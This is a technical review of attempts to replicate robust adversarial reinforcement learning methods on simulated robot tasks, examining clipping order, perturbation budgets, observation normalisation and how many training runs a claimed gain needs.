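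Virji and colleagues attribute the weak PPO results and the large variation between episodes to inadequate tuning, and they may be right. But the baseline used the same settings, so poor tuning could also have produced the one large PPO gain by holding the baseline back more than the RARL agent. They don't consider this, and they credit the gains to RARL. If only the bad results are put down to tuning, no outcome could have counted against the method. They recommend thoroughly tuning both algorithms on all three tasks next, which would help settle the question.

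Their study departs furthest from the original in its disturbance test, which uses a random force that doesn't respond to what the robot is doing. In an InvertedPendulum example described by Pinto and colleagues, the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, and the learned adversary pushed it in the direction of travel, so that the pole would fall unless the cart sped up even more. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the protagonist could have steadied the pole by slowing down. A random force applies the damaging push only by chance, and over many steps its pushes in different directions partly cancel out. On HalfCheetah and Hopper the random pushes don't cancel, but they act like a gusty headwind, varying in strength without responding to the robot.

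So this study doesn't test the claim about worst-case return. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023), which proposes a successor to RARL, makes a more demanding comparison. It reports average performance over ten seeds, both with no adversary and against an adversary trained on the frozen protagonist. Virji and colleagues could have run the same test with their existing code by continuing to train the adversary after freezing the protagonist.

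Their result for changed mass also seems to conflict with that of Zouitine and colleagues, whose own TD3 version of RARL did worse on average than plain TD3 on Hopper. The two teams varied different things over different ranges, so both results could be correct. Together they suggest that RARL's advantage under changed physics depends on which changes a team tests.

### Two versions of a replication on HalfCheetah

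Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) mainly studied a new kind of attack in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*. An ordinary adversary sees only the state of the simulated world, while their white-box adversary also sees inside its target, such as the activity in a hidden layer of the target's network. They showed that this access makes attacks on football-playing agents stronger, then asked whether training against such an adversary would make an agent more robust than RARL does.

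To find out, they trained PPO agents on HalfCheetah with no adversary, with ordinary adversaries and with white-box adversaries. They call the version with ordinary adversaries RARL, but it differs from the 2017 method in two ways. The adversaries alter the motor commands instead of applying force to the body, and the program picks one of three adversaries at random for each episode. Vinitsky and colleagues introduced such a population of adversaries in 2020 as an extension of RARL, which later work calls RAP. The replication is therefore closer to RAP than to the original RARL.

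Casper and colleagues trained 50 agents of each kind for 2.5 million time steps and kept the 25 with the best final performance. They tested these under 64 combinations of mass and friction, with no adversary present. They report replicating the earlier finding that RARL agents cope better with changed physics than agents trained alone. White-box training brought no clear improvement over ordinary RARL.

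This result is useful because it draws on far more training runs than Virji and colleagues had, but "replicate" overstates how secure it is. The statistical tests all compare the white-box agents with one of the other groups. The white-box agents beat those trained alone (p = 0.036), but no test compares ordinary RARL with training alone, which is the comparison that matters for the 2017 claim.

Results from only the better half of the agents also don't show what a user should expect from a new training run. If an adversary helps mainly by preventing bad runs, as the 2017 results on Hopper suggest, keeping only the better half hides much of its benefit. The selection would also hide the extra failures if training against an adversary failed more often than ordinary training.

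Another version of the same work came out differently. Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman, in *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented at a workshop in February 2023, used SAC in place of PPO and included Hopper. (It seems to be the earlier version, because a caption in the PPO paper still mentions Hopper and 20 agents.) They trained 40 agents of each kind, kept the best 20, and again averaged over 64 combinations of mass and friction:

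| Task | No adversary | RARL | White-box RARL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 902 | 914 | 1,019 |
| Hopper | 673 | 645 | 716 |

Ordinary RARL gained 12 points on HalfCheetah and lost 28 on Hopper, so these results give practically no support to the 2017 claim. The white-box agents did best on both tasks, and the workshop paper presents white-box training as an improvement, but the evidence for that is modest. On HalfCheetah the p-values were 0.085 against training alone and 0.111 against RARL, and on Hopper they were 0.095 and 0.009. Only the improvement over RARL on Hopper is clear, and RARL had done worse on that task than training without an adversary.

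With PPO, ordinary RARL helped and white-box access added nothing, while with SAC, white-box access helped and ordinary RARL did not. The learning algorithm is the obvious explanation, but the training length and the number of agents also changed. The differences may also be due to chance, since most of the SAC averages are close.

The two reimplementations do agree on clean return. In both, the three groups performed about equally well with no adversary and standard physics, though in the SAC version the HalfCheetah agents trained alone seemed to do best. Neither reproduced Pinto and colleagues' most surprising claim, that the adversary improves ordinary performance.

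### A ball on a plate

Treede's master's thesis at the Technical University of Darmstadt, *Learning Robust Control Policies from Simulations with Perturbed Parameters*, stayed closer to the original in using TRPO and rllab, as Pinto and colleagues had. The task was new. A robot arm holds a plate and has to tilt it so that a ball comes to rest in the middle.

Treede tested four limits on the adversary's force, with five training runs for each. At the largest, 1 newton, the protagonist learned nothing useful. The three smaller limits gave similar average returns, but with limits of 0.001 and 0.1 newtons, the ball was still rolling at about 0.5 metres per second at the end of the episode, so those agents hadn't solved the task even under standard physics. Only the 0.01 newton limit produced a policy worth comparing with the baseline.

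That policy was better than plain TRPO in some conditions and worse in others. When rolling friction was higher than in training, it brought the ball to within 0.1 metres of the target even in the worst case, while the baseline's error was more than twice as large. When rolling friction was lower than in training, none of the RARL policies got the ball close to the target, and the baseline was much more robust. When the ball's centre of mass was moved, RARL did better if the change made the ball more stable and worse if it made the ball easier to set rolling.

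The pattern makes physical sense. Treede describes the RARL policy as more aggressive, which helps when high friction slows the ball and hurts when friction is low. The results at higher friction also fit Pinto and colleagues' argument that extra friction resembles an opposing force. That argument doesn't extend to lower friction, where an agent that has learned to overcome resistance may overshoot.

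Treede also tested EPOpt, a method that trains on randomly drawn physics with no adversary. In contrast to RARL, EPOpt was more cautious and did better at low friction, but it couldn't solve the task at high friction. On this task, each method improved results at one end of the friction range and worsened them at the other, so neither simply widened the range of physics the robot could handle. RARL would have looked robust in a test that only raised friction and harmful in one that only lowered it.

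Treede's choice of simulator also mattered. He compared two physics engines, Bullet and Vortex, by rolling the ball down a plate held at a fixed angle, where its acceleration should stay constant. In Bullet, the acceleration jumped between two values for some combinations of ball size and friction, apparently because the ball was slipping or bouncing. He ran the remaining experiments in Vortex alone. Without this check, the results of a friction test could have reflected a fault in the engine.

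### A comparison on cart-pole

The least favourable comparison for RARL comes from an engineering blog at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) compared ready-made implementations of PPO, SAC, RARL and RAP on cart-pole, using a library for testing safe robot control.

Glossop disturbed the trained agents by applying a force to the top of the pole, adding an error to the motor command, or adding an error to the observed state. Each disturbance was constant noise, a sudden lasting change, a brief pulse or one of two kinds of repeating wave. She tested each at increasing strengths and averaged the results over 25 test episodes.

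PPO trained without an adversary had the highest reward most often and was the most robust overall. RARL and SAC came next, and RAP was often less stable than either. RARL did best when noise affected the motor commands and when one repeating wave was applied to the pole at low strength. But under constant noise on the pole, which resembles the forces RARL trains agents to withstand, neither RARL nor RAP was noticeably better than the ordinary agents.

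She also asked whether simple noise during training could replace the adversary. She trained PPO and RAP agents at various noise levels and tested each at other levels. Agents trained without noise generally did best, even in noisy tests, and doubling the training time didn't change that. An adversary might still help where noise does not, because it targets the protagonist's weak points, but RAP's advantage over PPO in these tests was negligible.

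This comparison supports only limited conclusions. Glossop doesn't report how many agents she trained per method, and every test began from the same starting position. The score is an average per time step, and she points out that SAC sometimes scored higher because it failed quickly, which left fewer steps to average. As in Virji and colleagues' study, the disturbances were scripted rather than chosen by a learned attacker. Cart-pole is also an easy task, on which the four methods performed almost identically when undisturbed. The results are still evidence against a general rule that training against an adversary makes agents better at handling disturbances.

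### Action-robust training with discrete actions

Tessler and colleagues proposed two methods, PR-MDP and NR-MDP, but only PR-MDP suits a task with a short list of possible actions. NR-MDP blends two actions, and "push left" and "push right" can't be blended when the agent must pick one action from the list. PR-MDP only needs the adversary to choose a different action from the list.

The change to Q-learning, the algorithm behind DQN, is small. A natural training target has the same form as the one for PR-MDP's critic, with the highest-valued action in place of the protagonist's and the lowest-valued in place of the adversary's:

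$$r + \gamma\left[(1-\alpha)\max_{a} Q(s',a) + \alpha \min_{a} Q(s',a)\right]$$

No separate adversary network is necessary, because one table of value estimates identifies both the best action and the worst.

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes a student project at Technion. The students changed how the agent selects actions and updates its table on MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They then made similar changes in Dopamine, a framework mostly used for Atari games. They report that the robust agent beat the original on MountainCar when the test environment differed from the training one, and that the method also worked in Dopamine.

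The project extends the 2019 work and was supervised by one of the original authors, so it is not an independent check. The description doesn't give any returns or the number of training runs. The students write that they made thousands of graphs and selected the most informative. That is a sensible way to explore a method, but it is a poor test because some graphs would favour the robust agent by luck. The project shows at most that PR-MDP runs with discrete actions.

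### Missing reports

None of these studies is presented as a failed replication. The negative findings appear in papers with another purpose, such as the SAC averages in Casper and colleagues' workshop paper or Treede's results at low friction. Later research papers mostly criticise RARL's design rather than report that someone repeated the 2017 experiment and saw the gains disappear. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) sums up three objections: training can be unstable even on simple problems, the joint optimisation is inherently hard, and RARL doesn't model risk explicitly. The papers that raise these objections use them to motivate improved versions of RARL.

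Some failed attempts have probably gone unpublished. A student whose reimplementation shows no gain has good reason to suspect a bug or poor settings, as Virji and colleagues did with PPO, and little reason to publish. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) complain of fragmented implementations, inconsistent evaluation and poor reproducibility in adversarial reinforcement learning. They have an interest in stressing these problems because they are introducing a library meant to fix them, but the studies above support their complaint, since no two use the same combination of algorithm, adversary, task and test.

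More people have written RARL code than have reported detailed results. *Tensorflow implementation for Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, by the GitHub user Jekyll1021, is a version from a 2017 course at Berkeley. *Reinforcement Learning CS6700 Course Capstone Project*, by Maanav V and Nayak, implements RARL together with a related method. Working code is not a replication, because it would run even if the adversary made no difference.

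Such code could still save a future team a good deal of work. *Reimplementation of "Robust Adversarial RL" Paper* combines PPO with Pinto and colleagues' own task code and an old release of MuJoCo, and has separate scripts for training with and without the adversary. A team could run it with tuned settings and a few dozen seeds to test whether the large PPO gain on Hopper remains.

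## How do clipping and perturbation scale change the adversary's strength?

Papers usually give an adversary's strength as a single number, such as a force limit, a weight α or a budget ε. The same number can produce very different disturbances in two programs if one blends the adversary's action with the protagonist's while the other adds it, or if one clips the result in a way that removes the adversary's push. A reimplementation that copies the number but not how the original applies it may train against a much weaker or stronger opponent. That difference in strength can matter a great deal, since only one of four force limits worked in Treede's ball-on-a-plate experiments.

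### Operations called clipping

Clipping replaces any number outside a fixed range with the nearest end of that range. With a range of [−1, 1], 3 becomes 1, −1.7 becomes −1 and 0.4 stays the same. A training program may clip values in half a dozen places, but only some of this clipping limits the adversary.

DDPG and TD3 explore by adding random noise to each action. The noisy action may exceed the range the motors accept, so programs normally clip it. In the DDPG pseudocode of ObjectRL, a library of reinforcement learning algorithms, the agent adds the noise, clips the action, executes the clipped action and stores it for later training. This clipping affects the adversary only if its perturbation is already included in the action being clipped.

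TD3 also adds noise to the action that the critic evaluates when computing its training target. This noise never reaches the robot, but it makes it harder for the policy to exploit small errors in the critic. TD3 clips the noise, usually to ±0.5. The documentation page gym-pybullet-mobilerobot's *Twin Delayed DDPG* also lists "clipped double-Q learning" among TD3's changes to DDPG. That term refers to taking the smaller of two value estimates, not to limiting a value to a fixed range.

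PPO clips a ratio of probabilities in its learning rule. For each action in a batch, the policy tries to increase

$$\min\big(wA,\;\mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $w$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and $A$ measures how much better the action turned out than expected. With ε = 0.2 and a positive $A$, making the action 50% more likely earns no more credit than making it 20% more likely, so the policy has no reason to go beyond 20% in that update. When PPO trains the adversary, this ε affects how quickly the adversary learns. It puts no limit on how hard the adversary may push.

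The clipping parameter and the attack budget share a symbol, so they are easy to confuse. Zhang, Chen and colleagues released code for ATLA, a method that trains an agent alongside a learned adversary that falsifies its observations. Their example commands for Ant, a four-legged robot, set the adversary's PPO clipping to 0.4 and the attack budget to 0.15, through options whose names both end in "eps". Swapping the two values would allow perturbations more than two and a half times as large as intended.

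| What the program clips | Effect on the adversary |
| --- | --- |
| Exploration noise alone | No direct effect |
| Noise in TD3's training target | No direct effect |
| PPO's probability ratio | Changes how fast it learns, but not its largest push |
| The adversary's own action | Sets its largest push |
| The combined action sent to the motors | Can remove some or all of its push |
| The normalised observation | Can remove some or all of its false reading |

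### The order of adding and clipping

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), Vinitsky, Du and colleagues trained PPO agents on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant against adversaries whose actions were added to the agent's. They noticed that clipping the sum would let the agent "cancel" the adversary by keeping its own action at the limit, so they clipped the two actions separately, the agent's to [−1, 1] and the adversary's to [−0.25, 0.25].

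Suppose the agent's network outputs 3 and the adversary pushes by −0.25. Adding the push before clipping gives 2.75, which the clip reduces to 1.0, the same value the motor would have received with no adversary. Clipping the agent's action first gives 1.0, and the push then lowers it to 0.75. A program can also clip the agent's action, add the push and clip again. The table compares the three orders.

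| Agent's raw action | Push | Add, then clip | Clip, then add | Clip, add, clip again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 | −0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3.0 | +0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | +0.25 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The third row shows that an agent whose raw output is exactly at its limit does not cancel an inward push. It needs a raw output of at least 1.25. PPO can learn such outputs because its policies usually draw actions from a normal distribution, which has no upper limit. DDPG, TD3 and SAC usually pass the action through a function that keeps it between −1 and 1, so they can't produce such outputs unless the program adds noise afterwards. Getting the order of operations wrong could therefore seriously affect a PPO reimplementation but barely affect a TD3 one.

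The agent can cancel the adversary only by running the motor at full torque, so it loses fine control. This may matter little on tasks where the best policy uses full torque much of the time anyway.

The order of clipping had no bearing on the original 2017 RARL experiment, because its adversary pushed on the robot's body and clipping the motor commands cannot remove that force. In their replication, Casper and colleagues had the adversary act on the motor commands instead, so the order of clipping could affect their results.

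If the adversary is cancelled, the agent's return under attack will look excellent, as if the agent had become robust, so an ordinary training curve won't show the problem. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that a high return against an adversary may only mean that the adversary is weak, and a low return may only mean that the agent is weak, so they chose their settings by average return on a separate set of masses and frictions.

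A more direct check is to record how much the adversary changes the command that reaches the motor:

$$\Delta = \left|\,u_{\text{with adversary}} - u_{\text{without adversary}}\,\right|$$

Here $u$ is the command after adding and clipping, and the program computes both versions from the same state with the same noise. For the raw action of 3 and the push of −0.25, Δ is 0 if the program adds first and 0.25 if it clips first. A low average Δ is not necessarily a fault, because the adversary may have chosen small pushes. But if the adversary repeatedly chooses pushes of size 0.25 and the average Δ is 0.02, clipping is removing most of their effect.

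When the actions are clipped separately, their sum can reach 1.25, but the simulator may clip it again. A MuJoCo model file can set limits for each motor, which the simulator enforces whatever the training program has done. If those limits are −1 and 1, the robot behaves as in the last column of the table, where inward pushes still take effect but outward pushes at full torque do nothing. Vinitsky and colleagues don't mention such limits where they explain their clipping. A reimplementer can check for them by sending commands of 1 and 1.25 from the same state and comparing the robot's next positions.

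If the adversary pushes a motor command past its limit, clipping can stop the push from affecting the robot's motion, but the push may still lower the return. HalfCheetah's standard reward penalizes effort by subtracting 0.1 times the sum of the squared commands. With all six motors at 1, the penalty is 0.6 per step. If the program calculates the penalty before clipping the combined commands of the agent and adversary, and the adversary adds 0.25 to every motor, the penalty rises to about 0.94. This lowers the return by about 340 points over 1,000 steps. An agent could reduce that loss by using less torque, without learning to recover from a push.

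Vinitsky and colleagues got mixed results from a single adversary with a limit of 0.25 on all three robots. They compared it with ordinary PPO, averaging over ten training runs. On the masses and frictions used to choose settings, Hopper's return was 1,094 with the adversary and 1,182 without, and HalfCheetah's was 5,593 with it and 5,659 without. On eight further friction tests, the adversary raised Hopper's return from 472 to 913 but barely changed HalfCheetah's, which was 5,664 with it and 5,592 without. They suspect that Pinto and colleagues had more success because Pinto's team chose by hand where on the robot the forces would act. A difference in the adversaries' strength could also explain it, and is hard to rule out because the 2017 paper gives no force limit.

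### Replacing, blending and adding

The two action-robust methods of Tessler and colleagues use the same symbol α for different limits. In PR-MDP, α mixes the probabilities of the two players' actions:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\bar{\pi}(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the protagonist chooses action $a$ in state $s$, and $\bar{\pi}(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the adversary chooses it. In NR-MDP, α mixes the actions themselves, giving $(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar{a}$, where $\bar{a}$ is the adversary's action.

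If the protagonist's action is 0.9, the adversary's action is −1 and α = 0.1, the motor under PR-MDP receives 0.9 on about nine steps out of ten and −1 on the rest. Under NR-MDP, it receives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.71 at every step. The average command under PR-MDP is also 0.71, but the reduction comes entirely from the occasional steps where the motor receives −1.

Vinitsky and colleagues describe their adversary as an NR-MDP, but their formula adds the adversary's scaled action without reducing the agent's:

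$$a_{\text{sum}} = a + \alpha\,\bar{a}$$

With the same numbers, addition gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80. This lowers the protagonist's command by 0.10, compared with 0.19 for the blend, so the same nominal 0.1 is almost twice as strong in the blend.

Blending changes the command by $\alpha(\bar{a}-a)$, and adding changes it by $\alpha\bar{a}$. The two are equal when the protagonist's action is zero, so a blend with α = 0.25 matches an added push of 0.25. If the protagonist is at full torque and the adversary opposes it, the blend has twice the effect, and α = 0.125 is enough to match the same push. Because the protagonist's action changes during an episode, no single conversion works throughout, and a reimplementer has to copy the formula as well as the value of α.

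Blending has the practical advantage that the result stays within the permitted range if both actions are within it. Tessler and colleagues assume a range with this property so that every blended action is valid. PR-MDP has the same advantage because the motor always receives one player's action or the other's.

The relative size of a push also depends on the motor's range. A push of 0.25 is an eighth of the range for a motor that accepts −1 to 1, but only a twenty-fourth for one that accepts −3 to 3, as InvertedPendulum's does. Blending avoids this problem as long as both players' actions use the same scale.

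PR-MDP and NR-MDP can be compared exactly on the one-state problem from Tessler and colleagues' proof, in which the reward is the square of the action. Without an adversary, the best reward is 1. In PR-MDP, the adversary does most damage by playing 0, which reduces the expected reward to 1 − α. In NR-MDP, a protagonist that always plays 1 gets (1 − 2α)². Choosing between 1 and −1 at random raises the expected reward to (1 − α)², because the adversary can't tell which way to push.

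| α | PR-MDP | NR-MDP, fixed action | NR-MDP, random choice of 1 or −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

DDPG learns one fixed action for each state, so the middle column applies to NR-MDP here. At α = 0.1, the adversary reduces the protagonist's reward by 10% under PR-MDP and by 36% under NR-MDP. These formulas won't hold for Hopper, and on another task PR-MDP could have the stronger adversary. The example still shows that using α = 0.1 for both methods doesn't give them equally strong adversaries.

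### The search for α

Tessler and colleagues searched over α values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 on Hopper. They combined these with three ways of exploring: no added noise, Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise on the action, and noise in the network's weights.

PR-MDP did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. This is plausible because a very weak adversary changes little and a very strong one can make the task impossible. Tessler and colleagues chose the more cautious value, 0.1, because a larger α gives the adversary more control. They also chose weight noise because it was more stable and so seemed more likely to suit other tasks, although some configurations with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise scored higher.

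NR-MDP also often did well, but no clear trend supports choosing α = 0.1 with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, so that choice deserves less confidence than the one for PR-MDP.

Five training runs per configuration are too few to tell whether an α of 0.1 or 0.15 is better. The search also measured performance at changed masses with no adversary present, so it doesn't show which α would give the highest worst-case return. An agent that has to withstand an adversary at test time might need a larger α.

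PR-MDP may have failed on InvertedPendulum because α was too large. Tessler and colleagues also suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit every task. These explanations overlap, since an α that is moderate on Hopper may be too large for balancing a pole. Retraining on InvertedPendulum with α at 0.01 and 0.05 would take little compute, and if the return recovered, the adversary's strength would be the likely cause.

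On the wider set of tasks, Tessler and colleagues also tested the agents by replacing their actions with random ones at various probabilities. This resembles PR-MDP's training, except that random actions usually do less harm than an adversary's, so an agent that copes with random replacements at one step in ten may still fail when an adversary chooses the replacements equally often.

Changing α can affect learning as well as the disturbance. The protagonist's gradient is multiplied by 1 − α and the adversary's by α, which Tessler and colleagues liken to changing the learning rate. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore makes the adversary's gradient ten times smaller. Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient by its recent size, would largely cancel this reduction. With plain gradient descent, the adversary would learn much more slowly, so a poor result at α = 0.01 might come from an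 undertrained adversary.

In another experiment, they let the protagonist control the robot alone while collecting data but kept the adversary in the update formulas. NR-MDP retained most of its gain, so the adversary's presence in the updates seemed to matter more than its effect on the robot. PR-MDP needed the adversary in both data collection and the updates. Anyone reimplementing NR-MDP should therefore check the blending and clipping in the critic's training target as carefully as in the motor commands. If the program adds and clips in a different order in the two places, the critic will learn about actions that the robot never carries out.

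### Clipping in the action-robust code

Tessler and colleagues' pseudocode combines the two players' actions, adds exploration noise, then executes and stores the result without clipping it. The combined action is always within range, but the noise can take it outside, and the motors or the simulator may then limit it.

Suppose the blended action is 0.71, as in the earlier example, and the noise is 0.4. Their sum is 1.11, compared with 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 without the adversary. If a clip follows, the motor receives 1.0 in both cases, so the adversary has no effect on the robot at that step. With noise of −0.4, the commands are 0.31 and 0.5, and the adversary's full change of 0.19 reaches the motor. The adversary's average strength during training therefore depends on the exploration noise.

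Clipping matters more for NR-MDP than for PR-MDP in the chosen settings, because NR-MDP uses Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, which acts on the action itself and can push it out of range. PR-MDP uses weight noise, which changes the network that produces the action. If that network's output always stays between −1 and 1, weight noise can't push the action out of range.

The stored action can also be wrong. If the robot receives 1.0 and the program stores 1.11, the critic will credit the reward to a command the robot never received. ObjectRL avoids this by clipping the action before executing and storing it.

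The written account doesn't make clear where the original experiments clipped actions, so the reader has to check the released ActionRobustRL code. That check should follow one action through the line that adds the noise, any clip after it, the line that saves the action for training, and any wrapper around the simulated task that rescales or clips commands. The critic's training target needs the same check. If the code doesn't match the version used for the paper, it is safest to train with both orders and report both results.

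### Budgets on normalised observations

Attacks on observations have a similar problem with units. Programs often normalise each number in the observation before passing it to the policy:

$$z = \frac{o - m}{\sigma}$$

Here $o$ is the original reading, $m$ is its average and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, which measures how much it varies. A shift of ε in $z$ corresponds to a shift of εσ in $o$. If ε = 0.1 and a joint's speed has a standard deviation of 2 radians per second, the adversary may falsify that speed by up to 0.2 radians per second.

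In *SA DDPG*, the notes that accompany their robust version of DDPG, Zhang, Chen and colleagues scale the perturbation budget by each variable's standard deviation because positions and velocities have different ranges. Without this scaling, a shift of 0.1 could be large for one joint's angle and negligible for another's speed.

The drawback is that the same ε allows different attacks under different normalisers. If a second team's program estimates the standard deviation of that speed as 0.5, an ε of 0.1 permits a shift of only 0.05 radians per second, a quarter of the original. The estimates can differ even when both programs are correct, because each is computed from the states its own agent visits. An agent that runs fast and unevenly has widely varying joint speeds, so it faces larger physical perturbations than one with a slow, regular gait.

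An ordinary agent and a defended one can therefore face attacks of different strength even when ε = 0.1 for both. If the defence produces a steadier gait, the attack on the defended agent is weaker in physical units, which explains part of that agent's apparent robustness. Normalised units are still reasonable for claims about a network's sensitivity to changes in its inputs, but claims about faulty sensors should use physical units, since a sensor's error doesn't depend on how the robot was trained. Publishing the standard deviations lets others convert between the two, and repeating the test with one shared set of standard deviations would show how much the choice affects the results.

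The team should also freeze the normaliser before testing. If it keeps updating, the false readings will change the averages and standard deviations, and the attack's strength will drift during the test.

Some normalisers clip extreme values, for instance to [−10, 10]. If the adversary lowers a normalised reading of 10.3 by 0.1 before the clip, the change has no effect, because the policy receives 10 either way. If the adversary acts after the clip, the policy receives 9.9. Readings ten standard deviations from the average are rare in normal operation, so a limit this wide should seldom matter, but a narrower one could cancel many perturbations. The notes for SA-DDPG and ATLA don't mention such a clip, so anyone rebuilding these attacks has to look for it in the normaliser's code.

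The budget also depends on how the attack measures the size of a perturbation. In the ATLA code, Zhang and colleagues use an L∞ limit, which caps the change to each number in the observation. An L2 limit caps the length of the whole perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). For Hopper's 11 numbers, an L∞ limit of 0.075 allows a perturbation with a length of up to 0.075 × √11, or about 0.25. With an L2 limit of 0.075, an adversary that changed all 11 numbers equally could change each by only about 0.023. At the same numerical limit, the L∞ perturbation can therefore be more than three times as large, and the gap grows for robots with more sensors.

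### Attacks that keep the task solvable

Every limit so far is the same in every state. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes an attack too strong in some places and too weak in others. In the paper's example, an agent in open ground can recover from a badly falsified observation, but the same perturbation on a narrow bridge can make crossing impossible, however long the agent trains. If the bridge is the only route to the goal, the agent stops receiving the reward it needs to learn from.

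Their method limits the damage to the agent's prospects instead of fixing the size of the perturbation. An attack is allowed if it satisfies

$$Q_{\text{attack}} \;\ge\; Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,\big(Q_{\text{normal}} - Q_{\text{worst}}\big)$$

for every state and action. Each $Q$ is the return that the best possible policy for those conditions could still achieve from that point. $Q_{\text{normal}}$ applies with no attack, $Q_{\text{worst}}$ under the most damaging attack within an overall budget, and $Q_{\text{attack}}$ under the attack in question. If the normal value is 100, the worst-case value is 20 and α = 0.6, the attack must leave at least 68 achievable.

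Here a larger α means a weaker adversary, the opposite of Tessler and colleagues' convention. Setting α = 1 protects the whole return, and α = 0 permits the full worst case.

The value of α also affects which risks the agent learns to avoid. Suppose a safe route has a lower normal return than a risky one but a higher worst-case return. Under the strongest permitted attack, the safe route becomes preferable when its worst-case gain exceeds roughly α/(1 − α) times its normal loss. With α = 0.6, that factor is 1.5, so a detour that lowers the normal return by 10 points is worthwhile if it raises the worst-case return by more than 15. If the overall budget is so large that the worst case is equally bad everywhere, the safe route has no worst-case gain. The agent may then learn to recover from perturbations but won't learn to avoid dangerous places.

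An exact version would require the best policy against every possible attack, which nobody can compute for a neural network. Schott and colleagues instead use a slowly updated copy of the agent and train a critic to predict the return after perturbations of different sizes. At each step, the program considers 40 sizes, starting at the overall budget, with each size a quarter smaller than the last. It picks the largest one that the critic predicts will satisfy the condition, then draws the actual size from an exponential distribution with a 1% chance of exceeding that value. The definition's guarantee is therefore only approximate, because the critic can be wrong and the actual size occasionally exceeds the limit by design.

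This sampling makes most attacks much weaker than an attack of the selected size. The average draw is about 22% of the selected size, so with the overall budget of 0.3 that worked best, the average perturbation is at most about 0.065. The program also clips each draw at 0.5, which few draws reach. This limit is above the overall budget because occasional very hard attacks helped training.

Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah-v5. They trained a SAC agent normally for 20 million steps, then for another 30 million under attacks on its observations, with three seeds per setting. Agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 performed well across the full range of test perturbations, and 0.6 was best. Agents trained at one fixed perturbation size did well near that size but much worse when the test attack was considerably weaker or stronger. Drawing the size uniformly at random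 during training gave broader robustness, but returns were still lower than with α = 0.6, both with and without an attack.

The specialisation of the fixed-size agents could mislead replications. If one team trains and tests at the same ε, a second team whose normaliser doubles the attack size may find no gain, even though the method works as described. Testing at several attack sizes would show whether the gain is absent or occurs at a different ε.

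The evidence that the benefit comes from adapting to each state is weaker. The exponential distribution produces mostly small perturbations and a few large ones, unlike the fixed and uniform versions, so its shape could explain the benefit instead. Schott and colleagues partly address this by trying several upper limits for the uniform version. A better control would draw sizes from a similar exponential distribution regardless of the state. The study also covers only one robot, with three seeds, and only attacks on observations. The bridge argument applies equally to disturbed motors or physics, which Schott and colleagues leave for future work.

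Copying α = 0.6 isn't enough to reproduce this adversary, because the perturbation sizes also depend on the critic, the overall budget and the agent's progress. A second team would also need to record the sizes its program used and compare their distribution with the original. Schott and colleagues measure perturbations by L2 length, and their published settings include no observation normaliser, so their budget of 0.3 may be in the simulator's own units. If so, it has no simple equivalent among Zhang and colleagues' budgets.

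## How many training runs does a claimed gain need?

If a gain equals the standard deviation of return between training runs, a comparison needs about 16 runs per method to detect it. A gain half that size takes about 63. Many of the experiments described so far used 3 to 10 runs. Samples that small can establish a very large gain, such as the difference between an agent that nearly always fails under attack and one that usually succeeds, but they are weak evidence for the modest gains in clean return that papers often report.

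### Sources of randomness

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer et al., 2021) attributes differences between training runs to randomness in the task, the agent's exploration, its initial weights, and the software and hardware. Small differences at the start can lead to very different agents. On Hopper, one agent may happen to hop forward early and improve from there, while another learns to stay upright and collect the bonus for not falling. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam et al., 2017) reports that DDPG learned to stay upright on Hopper instead of hopping. When runs diverge like this, their returns can form separate clusters of good and bad runs, and the average may describe hardly any of the agents.

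Adversarial training adds a second learner with its own randomness. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced ATLA, in which the adversary has its own policy network and its own network for estimating returns. The adversary may quickly find a weakness in one run and force the agent to adapt, but learn slowly in another and barely disturb the agent. Results can therefore vary more between runs for an adversarial method than for its baseline. They could also vary less if the adversary mainly prevents bad runs, as the 2017 RARL results on Hopper suggest.

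Publishing the seeds doesn't remove this problem. Agarwal and colleagues point out that fixed seeds may favour one algorithm over another, and that rerunning with the same seeds doesn't show how an algorithm would perform with different seeds.

Unlike a training seed, a test seed only sets the conditions for testing a finished agent, such as its starting pose or sensor noise, so ten test seeds test the same agent ten times. For language models, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) likewise treats training seeds as the units of replication and warns that 200 evaluation questions are not 200 independent training seeds.

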